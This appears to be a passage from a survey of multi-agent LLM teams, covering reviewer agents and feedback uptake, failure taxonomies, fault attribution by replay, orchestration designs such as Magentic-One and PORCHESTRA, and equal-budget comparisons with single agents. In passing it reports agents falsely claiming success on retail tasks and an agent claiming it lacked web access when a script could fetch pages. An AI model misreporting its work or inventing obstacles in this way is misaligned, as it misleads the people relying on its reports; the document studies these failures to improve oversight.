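Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, directly measured the uptake of feedback. They ran gpt-oss-120b in every role on 4,181 olympiad problems and compared two kinds of team, a pipeline and a discussion. In the pipeline, a planner, a worker and a reviewer act in turn, and the reviewer either approves the answer or sends it back with advice. In the discussion, three equal agents share one current answer and must all approve it. Each team could submit up to three times to an outside judge that knew the solution and gave a hint after each failure.

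| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that drew criticism (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct criticisms after which the answer changed (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct criticisms after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that survived a false criticism | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
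| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its team solved fewer problems. A single agent with the same three submissions solved 78.8% using 48,000 tokens. Both teams solved more than that, but used eight to thirteen times as many tokens.

One logged problem asks for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded. The worker answered 1. The reviewer objected twice and the second time proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 and failed. Yang and colleagues present this as correct criticism that went unused. The reviewer was right to reject 1, but the correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's value, so the team would still have failed if the worker had adopted the proposal.

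Low uptake therefore explains only part of the difference. Correct criticism produced a right answer 5.6 times as often in the discussion as in the pipeline. The answer changed 2.8 times as often, and when it changed it was twice as likely to become right (30.6% against 15.1%). The discussion's openness to criticism also did harm, since false criticism turned 29% of the right answers it addressed into wrong ones. Review produced a net gain of 6.7 right answers per hundred submissions in the discussion and 5.8 in the pipeline. The pipeline made more resubmissions on problems it had already failed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the discussion's advantage came from better answers before review began.

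Two changes to the pipeline tested whether uptake was the cause. The first required the worker to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's point. The worker more often acknowledged the point but kept its answer, uptake fell to 20% or less, and the final score dropped from 85.2% to 82.5%. The second change placed the criticism next to the current answer in the worker's context instead of in a separate advice field. The final score rose to 86.3%, but uptake was about 23% to 25%, still below the unmodified pipeline's, so the gain must have come from something other than uptake.

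A repeat with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, on 835 problems weakens the explanation further. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise and its uptake was far lower, at 9.2% against 74.2%, but this time the pipeline solved more problems, 65.6% against 58.7%. The experiments show that a team can ignore a precise reviewer, but not that raising uptake makes a team better. If the reviewer is often wrong, raising uptake could easily make the team worse.

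### Why some reviewers help and others don't

These results seem hard to reconcile with the 17-design study, in which a separate reviewer improved every average. The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Could the reviewer run tests? | What its output did | Its model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Gave the worker findings to act on | One cheap model for all workers | 3.9 to 9.5 points better than no checking |
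| TeamBench, main ablation | No, it read the worker's logs | Certified the work or sent it back | The worker's own | 5.5 points worse than no reviewer |
| Tanveer | No | Triggered one revision | Three different models | 0, 6 or 12 points better than no review |
| *Precise but Uncoupled* | No | Gave advice that the worker could ignore | The worker's own | 4.0 points worse than discussion |

The most plausible explanation is the ability to run tests, but none of these four studies isolated its effect. Zhang and colleagues gave all their reviewers a live sandbox, while TeamBench gave none of its reviewers one. The closest evidence comes from the visual work in the 17-design study, where reviews did better when the reviewer had to look at the rendered result. An optimistic or echo verdict is also much harder to give when the instructions require test output. Tools aren't strictly necessary, since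 Tanveer's gpt-oss-20b had none and still helped. In mathematics, a reviewer can often check an argument by reading it.

When Tanveer changed only the reviewer's model and kept the worker's answers fixed, the gain ranged from zero to 12 points. In TeamBench, false acceptance ranged from 36% to 77% depending on the reviewer's model. Both comparisons show that the choice of reviewer model matters, but they don't establish whether a reviewer from a different model family helps by itself, because the models also differed in ability.

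A reviewer that only approves or blocks results can't be expected to raise the number of right ones. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes a final reviewer that could block an agent's result in 229 retail tasks. It blocked 83 of the 137 wrong results and 16 of the 92 right ones. The share of tasks in which the agent wrongly claimed success fell from 58.3% to 21.0%, while the share done correctly changed little, from 37.9% to 40.2%. Among the results it let through, 58% were right, compared with 40% before blocking, but users received only 76 of the agent's 92 right results. Such a reviewer is worthwhile where a wrong refund does more harm than a delay and a person can take over the blocked cases. No study here tested the same reviewer both ways, returning findings in one arm and only approving or blocking results in the other.

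Whether a worker should have to follow a reviewer's advice depends on how good the advice is. Only the changes to the pipeline tested this directly, and their effects were small and mixed. Tanveer's worker benefited from ignoring bad criticism, whereas the pipeline's worker missed repairs because it ignored good criticism. A sensible middle course is to make advice binding only when evidence supports it. If the reviewer supplies a failing test, the worker must make it pass or show that the test is wrong. If the reviewer only objects, the worker may keep its answer and give a reason, and the builder decides.

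### Auditing a reviewer before trusting it

The council that vets its suppliers could test a reviewer on 60 old reports, 30 right and 30 wrong, before letting it judge new ones.

1. *Collect known cases.* Use real mistakes where possible and plant others, sorted by kind, such as a slip in arithmetic, a source that doesn't support the claim, and a condition from the original request that the work ignores. *The More the Better?* (2026), which compares one agent with a team on a financial review task, scores each class of defect separately. A good average can hide a class that the reviewer never catches.
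2. *Reproduce the working conditions.* Give the reviewer the inputs and tools it will really have, deny it write access to the work, and hide the verdicts of other agents. Log any attempt to edit.
3. *Decide what a missing verdict means.* Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as approvals, which covered 16% of gpt-oss-20b's. The opposite rule can be worse. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search for mathematical proofs in which a review that failed to run counted as a rejection and approval had to be unanimous. With three reviewers that each crash 5% of the time, such a rule would reject 14% of perfect proofs. It is better to rerun the review once and then tell the builder that there is no verdict.
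4. *Score the verdicts.* Let H be the share of wrong reports that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right reports that it rejects. The balanced accuracy used in *The More the Better?* is B = (H + 1 − F) / 2, which is 0.5 for a reviewer that approves everything. If the council's reviewer rejects 21 of the 30 wrong reports and 3 of the 30 right ones, H is 0.70, F is 0.10 and B is 0.80. With only 30 wrong reports, the margin of error on H is about 16 points either way.
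5. *Follow each rejection.* Send the findings to the worker and sort the outcomes as Tanveer did. Suppose the worker repairs 12 of the 21 wrong reports, leaves 4 unchanged and miscorrects 5, and that it spoils one of the three right ones.
6. *Run a control.* Ask the worker to try the same rejected reports again without any findings. If it repairs 8 that way, the findings account for only 4 of the 12 repairs, and a plain second attempt may be the better purchase.
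7. *Apply the result to the real error rate.* The formula that Vasudev and colleagues used for interruptions works here too. The reviewer rescues 12 of 30 wrong reports (0.40) and ruins 1 of 30 right ones (0.033). If the council's agent is right half the time, review adds 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.033, or about 18 right reports per hundred. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer costs about one right report per hundred.
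8. *Choose the reviewer's authority.* This one misses 30% of the wrong reports. With an agent that is right half the time, a quarter of the reports it approves would still be wrong, so the council should use its findings but not let its approval replace an official's check.
9. *Limit what it can leave behind.* In *Viva La Vida*, wrong criticisms stayed in the system's memory and contaminated later work. Store a criticism only after a test or a person has confirmed it.
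10. *Repeat the audit* whenever the reviewer's model, its instructions or the worker's model changes. A better worker makes fewer of the old mistakes, and a more obedient one may act on criticism that its predecessor ignored.

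## Finding the fault and changing the team

When a reviewer rejects work, the builder has to find the cause, choose what to change, and decide whether a second attempt is worth the money. If the builder replaces the worker when the brief was at fault, the new worker receives the same bad brief, and the builder pays twice for the same error.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled MAST, the most widely used list of causes of failure. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, drawn from six experts' reading of logs from seven systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. Human annotators who applied MAST to the same logs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.77, and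 Cemri and colleagues used the model to label 1,642 logs.

| Group | Share of all faults | Failure modes, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
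| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 logs, gave the groups 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. Later work such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeats those figures.

Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop account for 28% of the faults, and a few lines of ordinary code could limit the damage from both. Withholding information and ignoring a colleague, the faults most like bad teamwork among people, together account for less than 3%. But these percentages measure how often a fault occurs, not how much harm it does, and some faults also occur in successful runs. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to single agents that diagnose breakdowns in computer systems. Incorrect checking was the fault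 that best distinguished the agents' failed runs from their successful ones.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which succeeded on 25.0% of a set of small programming projects. Clearer role prompts raised this to 34.4%, and a changed workflow with a further check on the finished program raised it to 40.6%. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 projects out of 32, so the repairs gained three and five projects, a difference too small to show which repair is better. They conclude that such fixes are not enough and that reliable teams need deeper structural changes. The results fit that view, since even the best version failed on most projects.

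Sometimes the team isn't at fault. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 published systems in one code base and found that between 22% and 57% of AgentVerse's errors were only malformed output, such as a list of recruits that the program couldn't read. The marking can also be wrong. AgentVerse scored 79.0% on a mathematics test when a language model compared its answers with the right ones, and 25.6% when a rule matched the text. It is worth ruling out both problems before changing a brief or a worker.

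A newer list of failure modes covers agents that work for different people, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, derived its 20 modes from more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models. No agent in any run went back to a source, unprompted, to test a colleague's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. If colleagues accept a report like this, no one tries again. A hierarchical team may do better because it has one owner and usually a reviewer, but a builder should still test a worker's "not available" before planning around it.

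### How often a model names the right culprit

To revise a team automatically, a model has to read the log and identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), using Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 teams in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not accurate enough for practical use. A system that relied on the best method to choose which agent to replace would choose the wrong one nearly half the time.

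Later methods try to reason about causes. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one such method, A2P, has a model work through what would have happened if a step had been different. Another, AgenTracer, trains a small model on failures whose cause is known because researchers planted the fault or replayed the run with a change.

Liu and colleagues' own system, MAScope, published in October 2026, identifies the type of fault rather than its source. They scored it on 851 MAST logs by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all 14 failure modes and so gives rare and common ones equal weight. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 from the log alone. A cheaper model, gpt-mini, scored 0.173, but 0.350 when given the team's communication pattern, the faults typical of that pattern and how often each occurs. Part of this gain probably comes from having the usual fault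 rates. The scores may understate the models' ability, because a language model produced many of the MAST labels and some of them will be wrong. Even so, 0.372 is too low for a builder to act on the diagnosis without checking it further.

The way a team communicates can help locate its faults. In builder-led teams, unusually many faults were failures of checking. In pipelines, where each agent passes its work to the next, agents more often withheld information or ignored it. The systems in the MAST logs also differ in other ways, which could explain some of this, but the pattern was broadly the same in 408 runs that used one program for every arrangement. The review is therefore a sensible place to start reading a builder-led team's log.

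### Testing a suspect by replay

If the log records everything the agents read, the builder can test an accusation by changing the suspect message and running the rest of the task again. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, turned this into a method called C3:

1. Return the team to the point just before the message.
2. Have the same model write several alternative messages from the same context.
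3. Let the rest of the team finish the task several times from each alternative.
4. Credit each message with its average result minus the average of the other alternatives.

Suppose we suspect that the fault is in the builder's brief. We continue the run four times from each of four versions of the brief and get 1, 3, 4 and 2 successes. A version's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three, so the first version's credit is 0.25 − (0.75 + 1.00 + 0.50) / 3 = −0.50, and the third's is 1.00 − (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3 = +0.50.

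Chen and colleagues also derive the noise in these credits. With n alternatives, B continuations in total and outcomes whose variance is σ², a credit has a variance of

σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

When success rates are near one half, σ² is about 0.25. With n = 4 and B = 16, the variance is 0.083 and the standard error is 0.29. The first brief's estimate of −0.50 is less than two standard errors from zero, so 16 replays are barely enough to identify it as the fault. Halving the standard error would take 64 replays.

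In a team of two small models that solved mathematics problems, C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations of each. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those from a fresh set of 16 continuations, where 1 means the same order. Two such sets of 16 had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A model trained to predict each message's value without replay reached 0.29.

The method did much worse on the opening message of longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the replays in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages similarly. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Most of this decline occurred because different versions of the first message in a ten-agent chain led to nearly the same results. Replays are therefore more informative for messages that later agents depend on heavily.

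Replay also requires a log of every tool result, stored memory and routing decision, and a way to score the result. Restoring the text does not undo an email a worker has sent or a change it has made to a live database. Chen and colleagues built C3 to train teams on problems with known answers, where many replays are practical. For a single failed report, a few replays of the most likely cause are more realistic.

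### Magentic-One: two loops and a counter

A builder can also change course when the team stops making progress, even if it hasn't found the fault. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a general-purpose team whose builder does this. The builder directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

The builder keeps two written records, called ledgers, and fills in the *task ledger* before work starts. According to *AgentX* (2025), which tested Magentic-One against other designs, the builder first writes a fact sheet that separates the facts given in the task, those to look up, those to derive, and educated guesses. It then reads its workers' descriptions and adds a plan.

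In the inner loop, the builder fills in the *progress ledger* before each step by answering five questions:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team going round in circles?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What should that worker do?

If the team is looping or not progressing, the builder adds one to a counter. While the counter is at most two, the builder carries on, which gives workers a chance to recover from small errors. Once the counter exceeds two, the builder returns to the outer loop, where it reflects on the failure, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan.

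In the bus example, suppose three searches in a row for winter figures lead to reports that the searcher can't open, which raises the counter to three. The builder would then move "published winter figures exist" from the facts to look up to the guesses, and plan to ask a neighbouring town for its depot's electricity bills.

Replacing this builder with a simpler one, which only chose the next speaker, lowered results on GAIA by 31%. That experiment removed the plan, the ledgers and the loop detection together, so it doesn't show what the counter contributed. The counter also depends on the builder's judgement of progress, and a worker that finds a new irrelevant page at every step may appear to be making progress.

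For routine work, an ordinary program can keep the ledgers. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), the order of the subtasks is known in advance, so the program hands them out, checks the form of each result and retries any that fail. If a subtask runs out of retries, the program marks the case as failed and keeps the log. This uses no model calls for the builder, but the program can't write a new plan.

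### Workers that ask for changes

Magentic-One's builder chooses every step, so it can intervene after each one. In designs that give a worker a whole subtask, such as AOrchestra, the builder waits until the worker finishes or runs out of steps. Feng, Li and colleagues argue in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) that this wait is often too long.

Suppose something goes wrong at a random moment in a worker's H-step run, and the builder has to respond within δ steps to save the work. If the builder can act only when the run ends, it will be in time only if the problem arises in the last δ steps, which has a probability of δ / H. For a 40-step run with a four-step recovery window, that probability is 10%, and the average wait is 20 steps. Shorter subtasks would cut the wait, but each worker needs some minimum number of steps to do coherent work.

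In the PORCHESTRA system, a worker can pause at any step and send the builder a message that describes its progress, requests a change and includes the tool results that support the request. The builder can change the worker's goal, context, tools or step limit, or stop the worker. If the worker continues, it keeps its whole history.

Feng and colleagues compared PORCHESTRA with seven other systems, two of which were single agents. GAIA2 tests assistants in environments that change during the task, for example when a reply to an email changes what the user needs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by PORCHESTRA and by the best of the other systems in each case.

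| Workers' model | GAIA, best rival | GAIA, PORCHESTRA | GAIA2, best rival | GAIA2, PORCHESTRA | SWE-bench, best rival | SWE-bench, PORCHESTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 39.8 | 47.7 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4 | 78.2 | 46.9 | 53.9 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.2 | 77.6 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 |

The paper's main reported gain, 9.1%, is the average relative improvement over these systems, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from GAIA2. On SWE-bench, where the code changes only when the worker edits it, PORCHESTRA leads by one point each time. This fits the argument about delay, since a worker in surroundings that don't change on their own has less reason to ask for a new brief. The comparison slightly favours PORCHESTRA in the two DeepSeek rows, because its builder always ran on Gemini 3 Flash while the single agents had only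 DeepSeek.

Being able to ask also saved money. On GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PORCHESTRA cost 36% less per task than the simple single agent, partly because each worker had fewer tools and a shorter history.

Feng and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by taking tools away from workers at random moments. Workers that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Feng and colleagues also had the builder check in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Frequent checks sped up recovery and helped on tasks whose requirements changed, but they interrupted the workers and could lower the overall score on GAIA2. When the builder was called only after an error or at the end, it missed problems that produced no error message.

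PORCHESTRA doesn't replace the reviewer, however. A worker can easily notice a missing tool, but it has no reason to pause when it misreads a source and doesn't notice the mistake.

The requests can also show where the builder went wrong. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the builder, and used another call to the same model to judge whether each request revealed a fault in an earlier decision. A vague goal counted as the builder's fault, but a change of mind by the user did not. This feedback raised the trained builder's score from 76.1% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 46.1% to 49.2% on GAIA2. The gains are small, but they came from the workers' own reports and did not require searching a finished log for the error.

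### Choosing the next model by what the draft lacks

Sometimes a model has sound instructions but can't do the task. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (Fang, Wei and Chen, 2026) describes WILC, in which one model reviews a draft and the system chooses another to repair it. WILC is simpler than a hierarchical team because each model attempts the whole problem.

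In WILC, all the models first answer the question. A coordinator, which combines the jobs of builder and reviewer, lists the faults in each answer. An answer with s faults scores 1 − 0.1 × s, and WILC keeps the best one as the draft. If the draft has no faults, WILC stops. Otherwise, it turns the question, the draft and the list of faults into a vector and predicts which model would do best next, using each model's record on about 1,400 earlier questions and on drafts with known faults. If it picks a different model from the previous one, the previous model also tries again and WILC takes the better answer. If that answer scores lower than the old draft, WILC returns the old draft and stops.

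For example, a charting program with three faults scores 0.7. If the next model's version has one fault, it scores 0.9 and replaces the first. If a third model then introduces a second fault, its version scores 0.8 and the user gets the 0.9 version. How well this rule protects good drafts depends on how accurately the coordinator counts faults. A fatal error also lowers the score by the same 0.1 as a missing axis label, so a broken program with one fault would beat a working program with two cosmetic faults.

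With three models of about 14 billion parameters, WILC averaged 87.8% over tests of programming, mathematics, general knowledge and charts. The best single model averaged 77.1%, and merging one answer from each model gave 84.3%. The choice of successor and the repeated repairs therefore account for at most about 3.5 points of the 10.7-point gain over the best single model, and using three different models explains most of the rest. On mathematics, where one model was already strong, WILC scored 90.0%, compared with 89.0% for that model alone.

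Having a model reflect on its own answer and try again, as in Reflexion, changed the three models' averages by −0.6, −0.5 and +0.2 points. For the criticism to be useful, a different model had to act on it, or there at least had to be a second draft to compare with the first.

### Seven possible changes

The log usually narrows down which change to make, and a builder can use it to pick the smallest one that would have prevented the failure.

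| What the log shows | Change | A case |
|---|---|---|
| The worker followed its brief, but the brief was wrong or left something out | New brief | In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, agents contacted colleagues mainly when the task named the documents those colleagues held |
| The worker lacked the means to do the job, or believed that it did | New tool, or clearer instructions about an existing one | The agent with the disabled browser could have fetched pages with a script |
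| A necessary job belonged to nobody | New member | The team that sped up graphics code needed a member to challenge the claim that the code could get no faster |
| Good briefs and tools still lead to the same error | New model | WILC hands a faulty draft to a model with a better record on such faults |
| One agent has to investigate and also keep track of the investigation | New split | Jha and colleagues gave the tracking to an ordinary program |
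| Somebody had the right answer and the team dropped it | New pattern of communication | In a forecasting team, a correct minority view disappeared when the agents criticised one another |
| Most of the log is about coordination | One agent | On GAIA2 with Gemini 3 Flash, a single agent solved 46.9% of tasks and five earlier team designs solved 18.8% to 43.8% |

Giving one worker a new brief or tool is usually the easiest change to try, because the other workers' results can stay as they are. Adding a member, however, affects the whole team. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that adding agents often disrupted arrangements that had been working, because the existing agents sent requests to the wrong place.

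Jha and colleagues' agents had to find the origin of a fault among many connected computer services. Working alone, an agent often never looked at the service that was to blame, or settled on an early theory and kept it. Agents were right in most of their runs 14% to 70% more often when the same evidence was presented in a better order. The researchers' redesign splits the work between a program, which decides which service to examine next and keeps the records, and the model, which judges one service at a time as the origin, a symptom or healthy. When a judgement changes, the program has the model re-examine the neighbouring services. The redesign scored seven times as high as the original agents on a measure that counts a diagnosis only if most runs reach it.

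The forecasting case comes from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who also saw a pipeline produce a confident forecast because its later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. They suggest, based on only three forecasts, that a team's layout could predict its likely faults. A reasonable way to avoid losing a minority view is to have the agents write down their estimates before reading one another's, and to have the builder ask about any that differ widely.

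The builder should make one change at a time if it can. If it replaces the model and rewrites the brief at the same time, a success won't show which change to keep for the next task.

### Repairs, breakages and when to stop

A second attempt can succeed without any improvement to the team. In Jha and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash found the right diagnosis at least once in 89% of scenarios, in most runs in 74% of them, and in every run in only 51%. In 38% of scenarios, the same agent therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A builder that changed a worker after a failure in one of these scenarios might credit the change for a success that was due to chance, so the proper control is to run the old team again.

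The evidence on whole teams mostly consists of net scores, which don't show how many failed runs a revision fixed and how many successful ones it broke. The small gains from rebuilding the plan in HTN-Orchestrate and from adapting the team in Captain Agent are both net figures, and either could be due to chance. Rebuilding in HTN-Orchestrate also took about 170 extra workers for each extra right answer. Tanveer's pilot counted both outcomes, though only for revisions of single answers, and its two useful reviewers led to more answers being fixed than broken.

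These results suggest keeping the old version until a check shows that the new one is better, as WILC does. They also suggest revising only after finding a specific fault, since another round would not improve a good result.

Jha and colleagues point out that repeated attempts are safe when results are easy to check, as with code that has tests, because the team can continue until one attempt passes. For a broken computer system, the only real test may be to apply the proposed repair, which could make things worse if it is wrong. More attempts then give the team more candidate repairs but no way to choose among them.

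Where a check exists, the decision to retry is a simple comparison. If a retry costs c, succeeds with probability p and saves v when it succeeds, it is worthwhile while

p × v > c

Each repair attempt is less likely to succeed than the last, since the easy failures are repaired first. The builder may overestimate its chance of success on the next attempt, so an ordinary program should enforce the limit on attempts. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working deployments, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

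### From a failure log to a revised team

Suppose the council has built the supplier-vetting team described earlier, which got 24 of the 40 old cases right. The team now vets a catering firm, Northgate, and reports that no court has ruled against the firm. An official remembers that Northgate lost a case over unpaid wages in 2022, when it was called Dale Foods.

| Step | Agent | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
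| 1 | Builder | Sends out three briefs at once, for court records, accounts and local news on Northgate |
| 2 | Accounts worker | Reports steady profits and mentions that the firm was called Dale Foods until 2023 |
| 3 | Court worker | Searches for Northgate and finds no judgments |
| 4 | News worker | Finds nothing of concern |
| 5 | Reviewer | Repeats the court search for Northgate, gets the same result and approves |
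| 6 | Builder | Writes that there are no court judgments |

The builder sent out the court search without waiting for the former name, which the team had at step 2. The court worker did what its brief asked, but a model reading the log might well blame it because it made the false statement. The reviewer then repeated the search, so it made the same mistake.

The council tests this by replaying step 3 eight times, at a total cost of €2.40. A stronger model with the old brief fails to find the judgment in all four of its attempts, while the original model, given the former name, finds it every time in four attempts. The test saves the council from paying for a stronger model that would not have helped.

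The revised team has the same members, but the accounts worker first looks up every name the firm has used, and the court and news searches start only after that list is ready. The reviewer must also search under every name. The builder keeps the finished accounts and reruns only the two searches, the review and the final report, for €1.80 instead of the full €3.50.

If the team can't repair a report, an official has to redo it, which takes €25 worth of time. Suppose past cases show that a first retry repairs 40% of rejected reports, a second repairs 15% of those that remain, and a third repairs 3%. The expected savings from the three retries are then €10.00, €3.75 and €0.75. Only the first two exceed the €1.80 cost of a retry, so the program allows two retries and then sends the log and the latest findings to the official.

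Before using the new arrangement on other suppliers, the council runs it on the 40 old cases. It repairs seven of the 16 failures and breaks two of the 24 successes, which leaves 29 successes. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two about one time in six, so the council reads the two broken cases instead of relying on the total. In both, the court worker found a judgment against a different company that had once used the same name. The builder adds the firm's registration number to the court brief, and the council runs all 40 cases again, because this change could also break a report that was right.

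## Testing whether the team was worth its cost

The council's rerun of its 40 old cases compares one version of the team with another, so it doesn't show whether the council needs a team. A team makes many more model calls than one agent does, and extra calls help a single agent too. AOrchestra, for example, cost about eleven times as much per GAIA question as the simple agent it beat, so the extra spending may explain part of its lead. An equal-budget comparison tests this by letting the single agent spend as much as the team.

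### Computation and coordination

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published PACE, a method that splits a team's gain over one run of a single agent into two parts:

team − one run = (team − best single agent on the team's budget) + (best single agent on the team's budget − one run)

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of more computation. A "single agent" here may reason for longer, or make several attempts and take a vote, as long as it makes each attempt without seeing the others. Nobody can know the best possible way to use a budget, so in practice researchers substitute the best one they have tried. The first bracket is therefore an upper limit on what coordination contributed.

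The worked example uses results from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark. One run scored 0.670, a majority vote over five runs scored 0.747, and a debate among five agents scored 0.715. The vote gained 7.6 points over one run and the debate gained 4.5, so the discussion lost 3.1 points (these differences come from unrounded scores). The votes were the debaters' own first answers, so stopping before the discussion would have been more accurate and used less computation.

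A team can sometimes be compared with a single agent even if their budgets differ. If the single agent did at least as well on the same budget or a smaller one, the team gained nothing from coordination. To show a gain, the team has to beat a single agent whose budget was at least as large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to log: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, separate attempts, and calls to tools or tests. The evaluator should choose which of these to match before seeing results.

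Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then audited nine published studies, including the loosely matched one by Kim and colleagues. Five of them compared teams with both a single run and repeated sampling. Teams beat the single run in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 they did not beat repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 gains over the single run were larger than chance would easily produce, so many were doubtful even before the comparison with repeated sampling. In the other 70 comparisons the team also beat repeated sampling, which proves a gain only where the sampling used as much compute as the team.

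Of the 516 team configurations in the nine studies, 356 failed to beat a single agent that used no more resources, 51 beat a single agent that used at least as many, and the other 109 were undecided. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so these shares don't estimate how often teams succeed in general.

### The same number of thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (April 2026) compared a single agent with teams that divided the same budget of thinking tokens, which Kim and colleagues call reasoning tokens. They tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. In two of their five team designs, a planner splits the question, workers solve the parts and another agent combines the results. These two are the closest to a hierarchical team, although the workers have no tools. The table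 shows the average percentage of correct answers over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens, at most | One agent | Planner, workers in sequence | Planner, workers in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
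| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, neither arrangement produced useful reasoning. At 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the best average, though debate came within a point of it at the largest budgets.

The single agent and the team had the same thinking budget, but it was only a cap, so they could use different amounts. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The team did worse despite writing about twice as many.

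Tran and Kiela explain the result with an argument from information theory. Let C be everything that the single agent can read, and let M be the messages that team members write after reading C. Copying or summarising can lose information about the answer Y but can't add any, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

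Real models don't make perfect use of a long or messy text, so a team can catch up with a single agent. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text Qwen3-30B read. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better, and masking 70% of the tokens had a similar effect. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. A team can also catch up by using computation that isn't counted in the comparison.

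### When the agents see different evidence

Most of this evidence comes from question-answering tasks in which every agent sees the same text and none has tools. The information argument applies there because debaters can tell each other only what the others could have worked out themselves. A builder's workers open different files and web pages, so they can report facts that the builder has never seen. A single agent could open the same files, but only if it had enough steps and room in its context window.

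A team may fail to combine evidence that is split among its members. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose among four candidates. Each copy saw the same four clues favouring a wrong candidate and two of the six clues favouring the right one. After three rounds of debate, the group was right 18.2% of the time. Agents that each saw part of the evidence and voted without communicating were right 1.0% of the time, on nearly the same number of tokens. Communication clearly helped by that comparison, but the debate still did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%. One agent that saw all the clues scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, compared with about 23,600 for the debate. The debaters mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of the questions.

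Although this experiment used a small model and an artificial puzzle, it suggests that one agent should read all the evidence when it fits in one context window. *OrchBench* (2026), which scores plans in a simulation, varied the context window size. With 16,000 tokens, the average team had a quality score of 0.725 and a single agent 0.423. With 128,000 tokens, the scores were 0.859 and 0.852. Leading models have million-token windows, so a task has to involve much more reading before lack of room alone justifies a team.

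### Equal-budget tests of hierarchical teams

There are few equal-budget tests of a builder and workers on long tasks, and their results conflict.

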